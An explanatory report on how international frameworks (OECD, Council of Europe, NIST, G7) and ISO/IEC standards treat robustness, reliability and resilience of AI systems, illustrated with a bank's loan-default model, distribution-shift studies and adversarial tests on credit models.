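# Robustness and resilience requirements for AI systems in international frameworks and financial regulation

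## What robustness, reliability and resilience mean, and how a requirement becomes binding

Governments, standards bodies and financial supervisors want AI systems to be robust, reliable and resilient. All three properties concern what happens when a system is in use and its data, users or surrounding equipment differ from what its builders expected. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to keep a level of performance when inputs or conditions change. Resilience is the ability to withstand a failure or attack, degrade safely and recover.

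Official texts describe these ideas differently, and some leave them undefined. The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to be robust, but does not define robustness (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). Financial firms must also take account of older rules on statistical models, computer systems and continuity of service, most of which predate the current interest in AI.

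### One loan model

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide on consumer loans. Developers trained the model on several years of past loans to estimate an applicant's probability of default from income, debts and payment history. The bank rejects applicants whose estimated probability is above a cut-off and charges riskier borrowers more.

The bank's model is reliable because its error rate hardly changes in ordinary months. In a recession, people with spotless payment histories lose their jobs, and patterns that held in the training data weaken. If the model's estimates stay about as good as before, it is robust. If they become inaccurate, the model was reliable but not robust, and its performance in ordinary months would not have revealed this.

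Later, the data feed from the credit bureau fails. The software detects the gap and stops issuing scores, and staff use a simpler scorecard, a table of points for a few facts, until the feed returns. Decisions are slower and cruder for a few days, but the bank keeps lending. This ability to keep operating through a failure is resilience, and it depends little on how good the model was.

### Distribution shift

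The recession is a case of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Even a routine equipment change can cause it. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, which changes how its images look. A model can also cause the shift through a feedback loop, in which its outputs alter later data. For instance, a lender that rejects a whole class of applicants never learns how they would have repaid.

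Developers usually judge a model on a test set, a random part of the historical data that they keep out of training. Since the training and test data come from the same period, a good result means that the model would do well if the future repeated the past, but it is little evidence of how the model would do if conditions changed.

Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, measured the difference on American mortgages from the years around the 2008 crisis. During the two-year window Tan examined, 1.3% of loans made in 2004 fell at least 90 days behind, compared with 9.8% of loans made in 2007. Tan scored the models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The baseline model reached 0.885 when the training and test loans came from the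 same mix of years, and 0.857 when it was trained on loans made through 2005 and tested on loans made from 2007 to 2009.

What happened when Tan tried to improve the model is more worrying than that seemingly mild loss. Adding unemployment and house prices as inputs raised AUC by 0.017 in the same-years test but lowered it by 0.002 in the crisis test, because the model had learned its cut-offs for those series during the boom. A bank that relied on the same-years test would have added them. A subtler use of the two series raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.014 in the same-years test, whichever random seeds Tan used to start the training. In the crisis test, ten such runs ranged from a loss of 0.011 to a gain of 0.018. The gain became dependable only when Tan averaged several models.

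AUC also doesn't measure calibration, the match between predicted and actual default rates. It measures whether a model ranks borrowers correctly, which a model can do while getting every probability wrong. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three kinds of model on 2013 loans from the online lender LendingClub and tested them on 2016 loans. AUC was slightly higher on the 2016 loans than on held-out 2013 loans. But the default rate in the data had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Shifting all the predictions by a single constant removed most of the error, but choosing that constant required the 2016 outcomes, which no lender has when it makes the loan. Shoeibi and colleagues also cannot tell why the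 default rate rose. The dataset leaves out loans that were still running, so part of the rise may come from which loans had finished.

The problem persists in newer models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3, a model pretrained for use on many different tables of data, ranked borrowers by risk more accurately than the other models in its benchmark but systematically underestimated the average probability of default.

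Calling a model "robust" means little without specifying which aspect of its performance has to stay stable and which changes it has to withstand. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls these robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*. For example, a bank that only accepts or rejects a fixed share of applicants needs the model's ranking of applicants by risk to stay stable. A bank that sets interest rates by predicted risk also needs the predictions to stay calibrated.

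Upstart, an American company that uses AI to underwrite consumer loans, ran into this ambiguity in 2025. Its conversion rate, a measure of how many applications become loans, dropped from 23.9% to 20.6% in one quarter while applications hit a three-year high. According to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025), the model had tightened lending in response to economic warning signs that soon faded. The chief executive told investors it was "overreacting", and the shares fell 14.8%. In its results announcement, Upstart (2025) had described its AI platform as "performing exactly as designed". Both descriptions can be true, because caution under uncertain signals was the intended behaviour if the aim was to avoid bad loans, but showed a lack of robustness to a few months of noisy data if the aim was a steady volume of lending.

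Robustness can come from a bank monitoring for shift and intervening, as well as from the model itself. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) followed credit models through yearly batches of loans from 2010 to 2018 and added up how much AUC and calibration error changed from one year to the next. Intervening only when the data had drifted far enough gave steadier results than retraining every year, at about 73% lower cost on their own scale, though the models ranked loans modestly less well. They use "reliability" to mean the pair of measures, AUC and calibration error, under whatever conditions each year brings, and "volatility" to mean how much the pair changes from year to year. In the sense used above, reliability means performing as required under given conditions.

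### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model err. For the loan model, that person could be an applicant who has worked out which stated income or loan purpose changes the decision.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks on LendingClub data, changing only details that an applicant could plausibly change. One attack, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that flips a prediction between "will default" and "will repay". Against a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, it cut the share of defaulters the model caught from 76% to 51%. Overall accuracy fell only from 82% to 77%, because most borrowers repay and the model still classified those correctly.

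A held-out test cannot detect this because it measures the model's average performance on applicants as they arrive, whereas an attacker searches for inputs the model gets wrong.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered examples to the training data. Under the attack used in training, it raised the share of defaulters the transformer caught from 66% to 94%. The 94% overstates how robust the model became. The same model caught only 68% on unaltered applications, and Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts inputs by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. Under random corruption of the inputs it caught 66%, fewer than the 74% caught by a model without adversarial training. A firm that tests its defence against only one attack can easily overestimate its safety. The experiments are also simplified and leave out the document checks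 that a real lender would make.

Lawyers may classify these two problems separately. Nolte and colleagues read the AI Act as covering unintended causes, such as distribution shift, under robustness and deliberate manipulation under cybersecurity.

### A robust system and a resilient firm

Policy documents on AI in finance often fail to distinguish three aims. The first is for the AI system itself to be robust, as when a loan model's estimates stay accurate in a recession.

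Resilience can also describe a firm that survives the failure of its AI system. Supervisors use the term operational resilience for a financial firm's wider ability to keep delivering important services through a disruption, whatever its cause. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common rules, defines it in *Operational resilience* (2026) as "the ability of a bank to deliver critical operations through disruption". Banks are to assume that disruptions will happen, decide how much disruption they can tolerate, and rehearse "severe but plausible" scenarios, including the failure of a supplier. Because the focus is on the service, a consumer-loan model matters only as far as the lending that depends on it is critical. A bank with a poor model and a well-rehearsed fallback could be more resilient than one with an excellent model and no fallback.

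The remaining aim is for a firm to survive attacks made *with* AI, such as convincing fake messages to staff or automated searches for vulnerabilities in its software. The target may be a payment system with no AI in it, in which case better validation of the loan model would not help. The bank would need ordinary cyber security, which the Basel Committee treats as part of operational resilience.

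### From voluntary to binding

A requirement can come in forms with very different force.

| Form | Who can enforce it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental principle | Nobody, against a firm | Governments press one another, or turn the principle into national law |
| Technical standard | Customers and certification bodies | Contract terms; refusal of a certificate |
| Supervisory guidance | The supervisor, indirectly | Inspections, findings, extra capital |
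| Regulation | The authority named in the law, and the courts | Orders and fines |
| Permission | The authority that grants it | Refusal, conditions or withdrawal |

Principles bind governments, and only politically. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, is a political commitment that the governments that adhere to it should try to carry out. A bank is not a party to that commitment, so it cannot breach it.

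A technical standard is voluntary as well, but a law can lend it weight. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally accepted in support of the law, enjoys a presumption that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. A company may still go its own way, and must then make the case for itself. (The Basel Committee's "standards" are something else: agreements among supervisors, which its members have undertaken to put into national rules. Its text on operational resilience is a guideline, and the Committee does not monitor countries' adoption of guidelines as it does for standards.)

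Supervisory guidance is the hardest to classify. It is a supervisor's published view of good practice, and ignoring it is not in itself an offence. But banks are supervised continuously, and almost everywhere they have a general legal duty to manage their risks soundly. An inspector deciding whether a bank's checks on its loan model meet that duty will naturally consult the guidance. If the checks fall short, the inspector can write a finding and set a deadline. If the bank misses the deadline, many supervisors can impose a capital add-on, which requires the bank to fund itself with more of its shareholders' money than the standard minimum and makes lending more expensive.

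The force this gives guidance depends on the supervisor. According to the law firm Davis Polk, American examiners long treated 2011 guidance on model risk (the potential for loss from a wrong or misused model) as though it were law. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with guidance that disclaims any enforceable standards and rules out supervisory criticism for non-compliance. The summary in the FDIC's *Agencies Revise Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, promising only that non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism. The agencies can still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices, as the accounting firm KPMG (2026) notes. The general duty therefore remains, but the guidance is less useful for enforcing it.

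A regulation can be enforced directly, since breaching it is itself the offence. A permission requirement goes further by putting the burden on the firm, which must persuade the authority before it can start, rather than acting first and leaving the authority to find any fault. For example, Upstart needed approval from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, for what Upstart calls the first national bank built on AI underwriting. Law360's *Upstart Gets OCC's Conditional Approval For Bank Charter* reports that the approval was conditional. That permission covers the whole bank. Others cover a single model, which the firm may not use for a given purpose until the supervisor agrees.

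### Four questions

Legal force is only part of what makes a requirement demanding. The AI Act is a regulation, yet the level of robustness it calls for is an "appropriate" one, and Tamponi and colleagues complain that it comes without metrics or thresholds. A bank could find precise guidance from an insistent supervisor harder to satisfy. Four questions allow a fair comparison between rules as different as these:

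1. What is defined? A duty to be "robust" leaves the firm to decide which aspect of performance must hold, and against which changes.
2. What must the firm test? For the loan model, a held-out test, a replay of the last recession and a rehearsal of the failed data feed would each examine a different property.
3. Who checks? It may be the developers themselves, colleagues who had no part in building the model, an outside certifier or the supervisor.
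4. What follows from failure? The answer runs from nothing at all, through a finding or a fine, to losing the right to use the model.

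## The OECD principle, the Council of Europe convention and the NIST framework

The general texts on AI cover every industry, and they answer the first of these four questions better than the other three. The main ones are an OECD recommendation, a Council of Europe treaty and a voluntary framework from NIST, an American standards agency. None of them allows anyone to fine a bank, and any influence they have on banks comes through the lawmakers and supervisors who borrow their wording.

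### OECD Principle 1.4

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles for trustworthy AI. Under Principle 1.4, which covers robustness, security and safety, AI systems should "function appropriately" and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk throughout their lifecycle, "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions".

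For the bank's loan model, normal use is an ordinary month of applications. Foreseeable use can include uses the developers didn't intend. If they could have guessed that the card department would use the model's scores to set credit limits, the model should cope with that too. Foreseeable misuse would include an applicant adjusting a stated income until the model approves. Other adverse conditions include the recession and the failed data feed. The principle doesn't limit these to foreseeable conditions, so the list covers almost every situation.

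Any limit therefore depends on the words "appropriately" and "unreasonable", and the recommendation defines neither. The OECD's commentary on the principle, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, refers to existing law, such as consumer protection, for what makes a safety risk unreasonable, and leaves governments to determine how far that law applies to AI. This works for the commentary's examples, cars and home appliances, which have long had safety rules. It helps less with a loan model. A model that underestimates defaults in a recession can cost the bank money and leave borrowers with debts they cannot repay, but it injures nobody, and without an attacker it is hardly a security risk either. That leaves only the duty to function appropriately, which the OECD gives no way to measure.

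The commentary also describes robustness as the ability to "withstand or overcome" adverse conditions, so the OECD's one word covers resilience as well.

In May 2024 governments added a second paragraph to the principle. Under it, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". At the bank, an underwriter would override the model by reversing one of its decisions, and developers would repair it by recalibrating its probabilities. Decommissioning it safely would require a replacement, such as the simpler scorecard, so the firm needs some resilience as well as the model. The term "undesired behaviour" is broad because the behaviour doesn't have to involve harm. Whether Upstart's lending model showed such behaviour in 2025 depends on which of the company's two descriptions one accepts.

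Governments made other changes between 2019 and 2024:

- In November 2023 they revised the definition of an AI system, mainly to cover generative AI and systems that keep changing after deployment.
- In May 2024 they moved traceability (keeping records of data, processes and decisions) and risk management out of Principle 1.4 and into Principle 1.5, on accountability.
- They also added a paragraph on information integrity to Principle 1.4, which has little to do with credit, and a reference to misuse and unintended uses to Principle 1.2, on human rights.

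The move of risk management to Principle 1.5 matters most to a bank. Principle 1.4 now describes the intended result and the ability to intervene in an emergency, while Principle 1.5 covers the routine work of achieving that result. It calls for risk management at every phase of the lifecycle and for co-operation with suppliers, which is relevant to a bank that buys its model.

According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles by the time of the 2024 update. The recommendation is also addressed directly to "AI actors", which include any organisation that deploys or operates AI, and therefore the bank. But nobody checks whether the bank has followed it. The only review is an OECD committee's report on how governments are carrying out the recommendation, due within five years of the revision and at least once every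 ten years after that.

### Article 12 of the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU. Once in force, the treaty will bind the states that ratify it.

Article 12 of the Council of Europe convention, "Reliability", is one sentence long. It requires each state to "take, as appropriate, measures to promote the reliability of artificial intelligence systems" and people's trust in their outputs. These measures "could include" requirements on quality and security. The words "promote" and "as appropriate" make this duty weaker than those on privacy and accountability, which require states to adopt or maintain measures to *ensure* a result.

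The article does not define reliability. According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, measures to assure reliability should address robustness, safety, security, accuracy and performance, as well as data quality and cybersecurity. This meaning is much broader than performing as required under given conditions. The Council of Europe expects technical standards and certification schemes to supply the detail.

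Article 16, on risk management, covers testing in more detail. States must have measures that require, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and again after any significant modification. The bank would test its loan model before launch and perhaps after retraining it. But a recession would not trigger a new test, because it changes the borrowers and not the model. The article also requires monitoring, which could detect the resulting rise in calibration error. However, the monitoring is for risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and such a rise is not obviously any of these.

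The convention is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, after Albania signed in June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed 21 in late October and only one ratification, which the Council of Europe (2026) received from the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention will enter into force three to four months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. No EU country has signed separately, so the missing ratifications will probably have to come from signatories such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom.

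### What the treaty would require of a bank

Even if the convention were in force and the bank's home state had ratified it, the bank could not breach Article 12, however badly its model performed. Every duty in the convention falls on "each Party", meaning a state or the EU.

The state's duty also depends on who uses the AI. The state must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, which would probably include a lender that runs a government loan scheme under contract. For other private firms, the state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

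The three declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database record different choices. Norway will apply the principles to private actors, Ukraine will take other measures that it does not specify, and the EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. In all three places, the bank's actual duties would come from national or EU law. Courts in some countries apply treaties directly, but usually only provisions precise enough to decide a case, and a duty to promote reliability as appropriate is hardly that precise.

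According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a state can meet the convention's requirements without passing a new law, because existing legislation, administrative measures and even voluntary measures can be enough. The report mentions decisions on creditworthiness among the uses whose effects states should consider. After considering them, a government could conclude that its bank supervisors already check credit models and take no further action.

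An applicant the model wrongly rejected would gain little from Article 12 either. The convention calls for remedies, including a way to complain to an authority, but only for violations of human rights. An inaccurate estimate of default risk is not in itself a violation. If the model discriminated, the applicant would have a better case under a different article.

Enforcement against states is also mild. Each state must appoint an independent body to oversee compliance and report to the other parties within two years of joining. The convention does not create a court or provide for fines. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

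### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released its framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page states that the framework is for voluntary use. It is the only one of the three texts that tries to define its terms precisely.

NIST's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. "Valid and reliable" is the base for the others, and "secure and resilient" is a separate characteristic. Most of the definitions come from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 international vocabulary of trustworthiness. It covers technology in general, unlike ISO/IEC 22989, which is specific to AI.

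NIST takes its definitions of reliability, robustness and accuracy from TS 5723 and groups all three under "valid and reliable". Reliability and robustness mean much the same as above, and accuracy means closeness to the true values. The definition of validation, which is confirmation by objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use, comes from ISO 9000.

Under "secure and resilient", NIST adapts the TS 5723 definition of resilience, which allows a system to degrade "safely and gracefully when this is necessary". Security includes resilience and adds protection against attacks. NIST lists adversarial examples as a security concern, which matches how Nolte and colleagues divide the subject in the AI Act.

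The distinction between robustness and resilience is useful, but the two overlap. A recession tests whether the loan model keeps its performance in new circumstances, which is robustness, but it is also an unexpected change in the environment, which NIST puts under resilience. The chapter also describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an adverse event. A bank that switches to its scorecard for months has degraded gracefully, so it would meet the first description of resilience, but it would not meet the second until the model was running again.

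NIST also warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict, as they did when Tan added unemployment and house prices to the mortgage model.

On measurement, the chapter is more specific than the OECD or the Council of Europe. For the loan model, an organisation following it would:

- measure false positives and false negatives, meaning good borrowers whom the model rejects and defaulters whom it accepts
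- use realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and document the test method
- show that the results generalise beyond the training conditions
- consider breaking the results down by segment, such as first-time borrowers
- examine how well staff and the model work together
- keep testing or monitoring after deployment, with human intervention where the system cannot detect or correct its own errors

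A bank that did all this would probably have noticed most of the problems in the credit studies described earlier, because NIST's call for evidence beyond the training conditions should lead it to test its models on data from a recession. However, NIST leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgement, so two banks could follow the framework faithfully and accept very different losses of accuracy.

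The framework is now under revision. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these subjects bears on reliability or resilience, though a revision could go further than the instruction. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, still listed the removal as a task. In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a version of the framework for operators of critical infrastructure.

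NIST is also changing its basic term. A topic page that it modified in September 2026 is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). In November NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that refers to "SI systems" and concentrates on agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. It is meant to give later standards a common language for security, so it may eventually add detail to the "secure" half of "secure and resilient".

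### Testing before and after release

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima process. The code is also voluntary, but it is clearer about when to test and who should do it. Under the code, developers should test before release and throughout deployment, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. Their methods should include red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. After release, developers should look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse.

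The code covers the most advanced systems, so it does not apply to the bank's loan model. If the bank also used a large language model to read applicants' documents, the code could apply to that model's developer, and the bank could ask to see the test results.

The main wordings compare as follows.

| Text | What should hold | Under which conditions | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, Principle 1.4 | Systems function appropriately, without unreasonable risk | Normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, other adverse conditions | Governments and all AI actors; not binding |
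| Council of Europe, Article 12 | Reliability, and trust in outputs | None named | States that ratify; binding once in force |
| NIST, "valid and reliable" | Performance as required, at a steady level | Expected use, and a variety of circumstances | Organisations that choose to |
| NIST, "secure and resilient" | Functions continue, or degrade safely and recover | Unexpected events and changes; attacks | Organisations that choose to |

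### Too general to breach?

A bank cannot breach any of these texts, because the OECD's principle and NIST's framework are voluntary and the convention addresses states. Even a state could be shown to have failed to promote reliability "as appropriate" only if it had done very little.

Defenders reply that the texts are deliberately general. The Council of Europe says the drafters wanted principles that states could apply flexibly as contexts change. The OECD argues that governments can adapt non-binding principles to their own circumstances, and that the EU, the Council of Europe, Japan and the United States have used its definitions in their rules. On this view, the texts provide shared terms that later laws use in binding rules.

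The OECD's influence is clearest in the definition of an AI system. The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 uses the OECD's 2019 wording, including the phrases "human-defined objectives" and "real or virtual environments". The OECD has since dropped both phrases, but they remain in the American statute. The Council of Europe's convention takes the 2023 wording and changes little more than "can influence" to "may influence". The EU's AI Act also follows the 2023 wording closely. The definition determines which systems a law covers. A loan model that learned from past loans meets it, but a scorecard whose points were chosen by experienced lenders probably does not, since the Council of Europe contrasts AI with software that runs only on rules written by people.

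These texts use related terms for robustness, but it is hard to show that later laws took their robustness requirements from the OECD. The AI Act requires "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", but its preamble refers to guidelines from the EU's own expert group, which had listed "technical robustness and safety" in April 2019, a month before governments adopted the OECD recommendation. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" was already in the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006. The convention's drafters took the OECD principles into account but still chose the word "reliability". NIST took its definitions from ISO and IEC.

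In the EU, the timing also weakens the case for the convention's importance. The AI Act dates from June 2024, three months before the convention opened for signature, and the EU now presents the Act as its means of implementing the convention. The convention therefore adds almost nothing for a European bank at present. It could matter later if the EU weakened the Act while the convention was in force, because the EU would still have to meet its commitments to the other parties in some way.

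General principles can also gain force through interpretation. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the treaty's principles, including reliability, can guide the development of human rights standards. A court could then interpret an existing right in light of Article 12. This is plausible, but it would affect a bank only if someone could present an unreliable model as a human-rights problem.

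NIST's work has entered law more directly. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, as enacted in 2025, offers a defence to some companies that discover their own violations, if they substantially comply with NIST's companion profile on generative AI or another recognised risk framework. The act prohibits conduct such as intentional discrimination, so it does not make robustness compulsory, but the defence gives companies a legal reason to follow a voluntary text. Because the act refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote by the Texas legislature.

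## The ISO/IEC standards for defining and testing robustness

The general texts leave a bank to devise its own robustness tests. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) provide more detailed instructions through their joint committee on AI. The committee's standards define what should stay stable and explain how to measure whether it does. They are voluntary, and the ones on robustness do not set a passing threshold.

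### Definitions in ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC (2022) published the committee's vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, partly so that buyers could compare AI products on properties such as these:

- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances".
- Reliability is the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results".
- Resilience is the ability to return to working order quickly after an incident.

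No system is robust in this literal sense. The bank's loan model, for example, could not stay accurate if the credit bureau sent random numbers. Tests under the standards therefore check only whether a system's loss of performance stays within a permitted limit in specified circumstances.

The definition of resilience covers recovery but not degrading safely, so running on the bank's backup scorecard for a long time would not count as resilience. It might count under ISO/IEC 9837, a standard on the resilience of systems in general that ISO/IEC (2026) published in June. In the draft, ISO/IEC (2024) defined resilience as the ability to provide the required capability in the face of adversity, and noted that the requirement itself can be different during the adversity, so slower and cruder lending could be enough.

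### Why ISO/IEC 25059 puts robustness under reliability

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a structured checklist of the qualities a product should have. It extends ISO/IEC 25010, an older checklist for all kinds of software. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* summarises the older checklist's definition of reliability as performing specified functions under specified conditions for a specified time. The older checklist divides reliability into faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability, and ISO/IEC 25059 adds robustness.

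The older checklist probably explains the choice. The reference page *Reliability* defines fault tolerance as operating as intended despite hardware or software faults. A machine-learning model can also go wrong without such faults. In a recession, the loan software runs correctly on valid inputs, but its estimates are off. Robustness extends the idea from faults in the system to changes in its circumstances, so it fits naturally beside fault tolerance.

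The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), also changes the definition slightly. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its "functional correctness" under any circumstances. According to a later draft quoted by arc42, the definition avoids "performance" because software engineers use that word for speed and efficiency.

Treating robustness as part of reliability is awkward, because reliability applies under specified conditions while robustness applies under any conditions. A bank can reconcile the two by including unusual conditions in the specification. For example, if the specification covers unemployment of up to 10%, a system must cope with a moderate recession to perform as specified.

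In a working paper on assessing reliability, the same committee treated reliability as the chance of running without failure for a given period, and stated that assessing it does not determine whether a system is robust (ISO/IEC, 2024). One of the paper's examples is a rule engine in a banking product. Engineers set a target of an 85% chance of running for 24 hours without failure, estimated through modelling that the engine had 45 hidden faults, then found and fixed them. (The paper gives the engine's original chance of running for one hour without failure as 10⁻⁸, which may be a misprint because it implies almost certain failure.) This work would not show how a loan model behaves in a recession. The project was still a working draft in May 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

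A supplier that advertises a "reliable" model under ISO/IEC 25059 could therefore mean any of five things, and a bank should ask which. CEN, the European standards committee, approved the 2023 edition as a European standard in August 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024). That approval does not by itself make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The 24029 series covers testing, and so far has three parts.

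Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) surveys the available methods and sorts them into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on test data, formal methods use mathematical proof, and empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement. Because Part 1 is a technical report, it does not impose requirements.

In Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) set out how to use formal methods. This is a full international standard.

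Part 3, on statistical methods, is the most useful to a bank, but ISO and IEC do not appear to have published it yet. They completed the draft in December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Voting closed on 28 April 2026, according to a project listing, and the ISO/IEC project page still listed it as under development in June. Its details could change before publication.

All three parts of the series concern neural networks, so they don't cover the logistic regression or decision trees that many lenders use. The statistical tests would still mostly work for those models, since the tests require little more than inputs and outputs.

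Part 1 describes testing as a cycle of six steps: state the goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide. The goals have to be specific. Being "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" is not an adequate goal, because a network could meet it fully or not at all depending on which inputs the tester picked. If the system fails, the tester goes back to an earlier step and may change the goals or the metrics. Such changes are reasonable during development, but they would let a bank revise the test until the model passed. The Part 3 draft makes that harder by requiring the threshold to be set in advance.

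### Domain of use

Before testing robustness, a bank has to decide which inputs the model is supposed to handle. Part 2 calls this set of possible inputs the domain and describes it by attributes of the environment. A face detector's domain might include only faces at least 40 pixels wide and mostly visible. For the loan model, the bank might specify salaried adults in one country, loans up to a certain size, and unemployment between 3% and 7%.

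The Part 3 draft distinguishes two kinds of robustness. In-domain robustness concerns rare or difficult cases inside the domain, such as an applicant who had five employers last year. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns conditions outside the domain, such as unemployment of 11%, and familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions. The draft's example of the latter is a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of speakers are men. An advertising campaign that attracted mostly first-time borrowers would have a similar effect for the bank.

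The bank sets this boundary itself. If it had specified unemployment of up to 12%, the same recession would be within the domain. The draft requires testers to cover the domain as fully as possible but lets them choose which conditions outside it to examine, so a narrow domain means less compulsory testing. But the bank then has no evidence that the model works in a recession, and its documentation will show this.

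The draft is not entirely consistent here, because its heading on in-domain robustness also covers distribution shift, which is mostly an out-of-domain problem.

### Stability, sensitivity and reachability

Maintaining performance can mean several things, so the tester may also need to specify how the system should respond to a change.

Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes. For example, if an applicant misspells an employer's name, the decision should not change. A tester can check whether the output is stable over a given range of input changes, or look for the largest range over which it is stable.

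Sensitivity concerns how much the output changes when an input changes. If stated income falls by 2%, the bank might accept a rise in the estimated probability of default of at most one percentage point. Too little change can also be a fault, because a model should respond when an applicant loses a job. A note in the published Part 2 wrongly describes a more sensitive network as *less* likely to respond to informative changes. The 2022 draft was correct on this point, so the error looks like an editing mistake.

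Reachability applies to a system that acts repeatedly, where each action affects the next input. The tester checks whether the system can ever enter a particular set of states. Suppose software raises customers' credit limits each month according to how much they borrow. Each increase could look reasonable, but over many months they could raise a customer's limit far above what the bank would have approved at once. Tests of stability and sensitivity would miss this because they treat each input separately.

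Both parts also include relevance, which is how much each input influences the output. A person has to judge whether that influence is acceptable, and the Part 3 draft warns that generalising from such judgements can amplify the person's bias.

### The Part 3 procedure

The tester first names the perturbations, meaning the changes that the system should withstand, and describes their type, range and intensity. The tester can find them by breaking down the domain. For a self-driving car this gives weather, lighting and road conditions, and for the loan model it might give job losses, house prices, missing credit bureau data and misreported income. The tester can also work back from failures in use. The draft requires testing each perturbation separately where possible, and also testing meaningful combinations. Combinations matter for a bank because job losses and falling house prices tend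 to occur together.

Next, the tester sets a threshold before the assessment and justifies it in writing. The threshold should reflect the task, the domain, the use and existing good practice. The draft suggests no numbers. TS 25058, the guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2024), suggests none either, on the grounds that thresholds vary with the nature of each system. This is reasonable, since a ten-point fall in accuracy has different consequences in a film recommender and a loan model. But a bank could permit a 20-point fall and still follow the procedure if it documented a reason. An auditor could check that the threshold was set before the test, but could not use the standard to show that 20 points was too many.

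The tester then measures, usually in one of three ways.

| Measure | What the tester calculates | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Performance on ordinary data minus performance on changed data | The drop is below the permitted drop |
| Failure rate | Share of targeted tests in which the response is unacceptable | The share is below the permitted share |
| Probability of violation | Estimated chance that a change within a given range produces an unacceptable response | The chance is below a critical probability |

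Measuring the drop in performance suits broad changes such as a recession, but it requires the true outcomes, which for loans can take years to arrive. The bank will therefore learn about a loss of accuracy late when it repeats the test after release, as the draft requires.

A failure rate suits changes that the tester can produce at will. To check stability, the bank could take 2,000 old applications, add a typo to each and count how many decisions changed. If 30 did, the failure rate would be 1.5%. The bank wouldn't need to know who repaid, so it could run this test every week.

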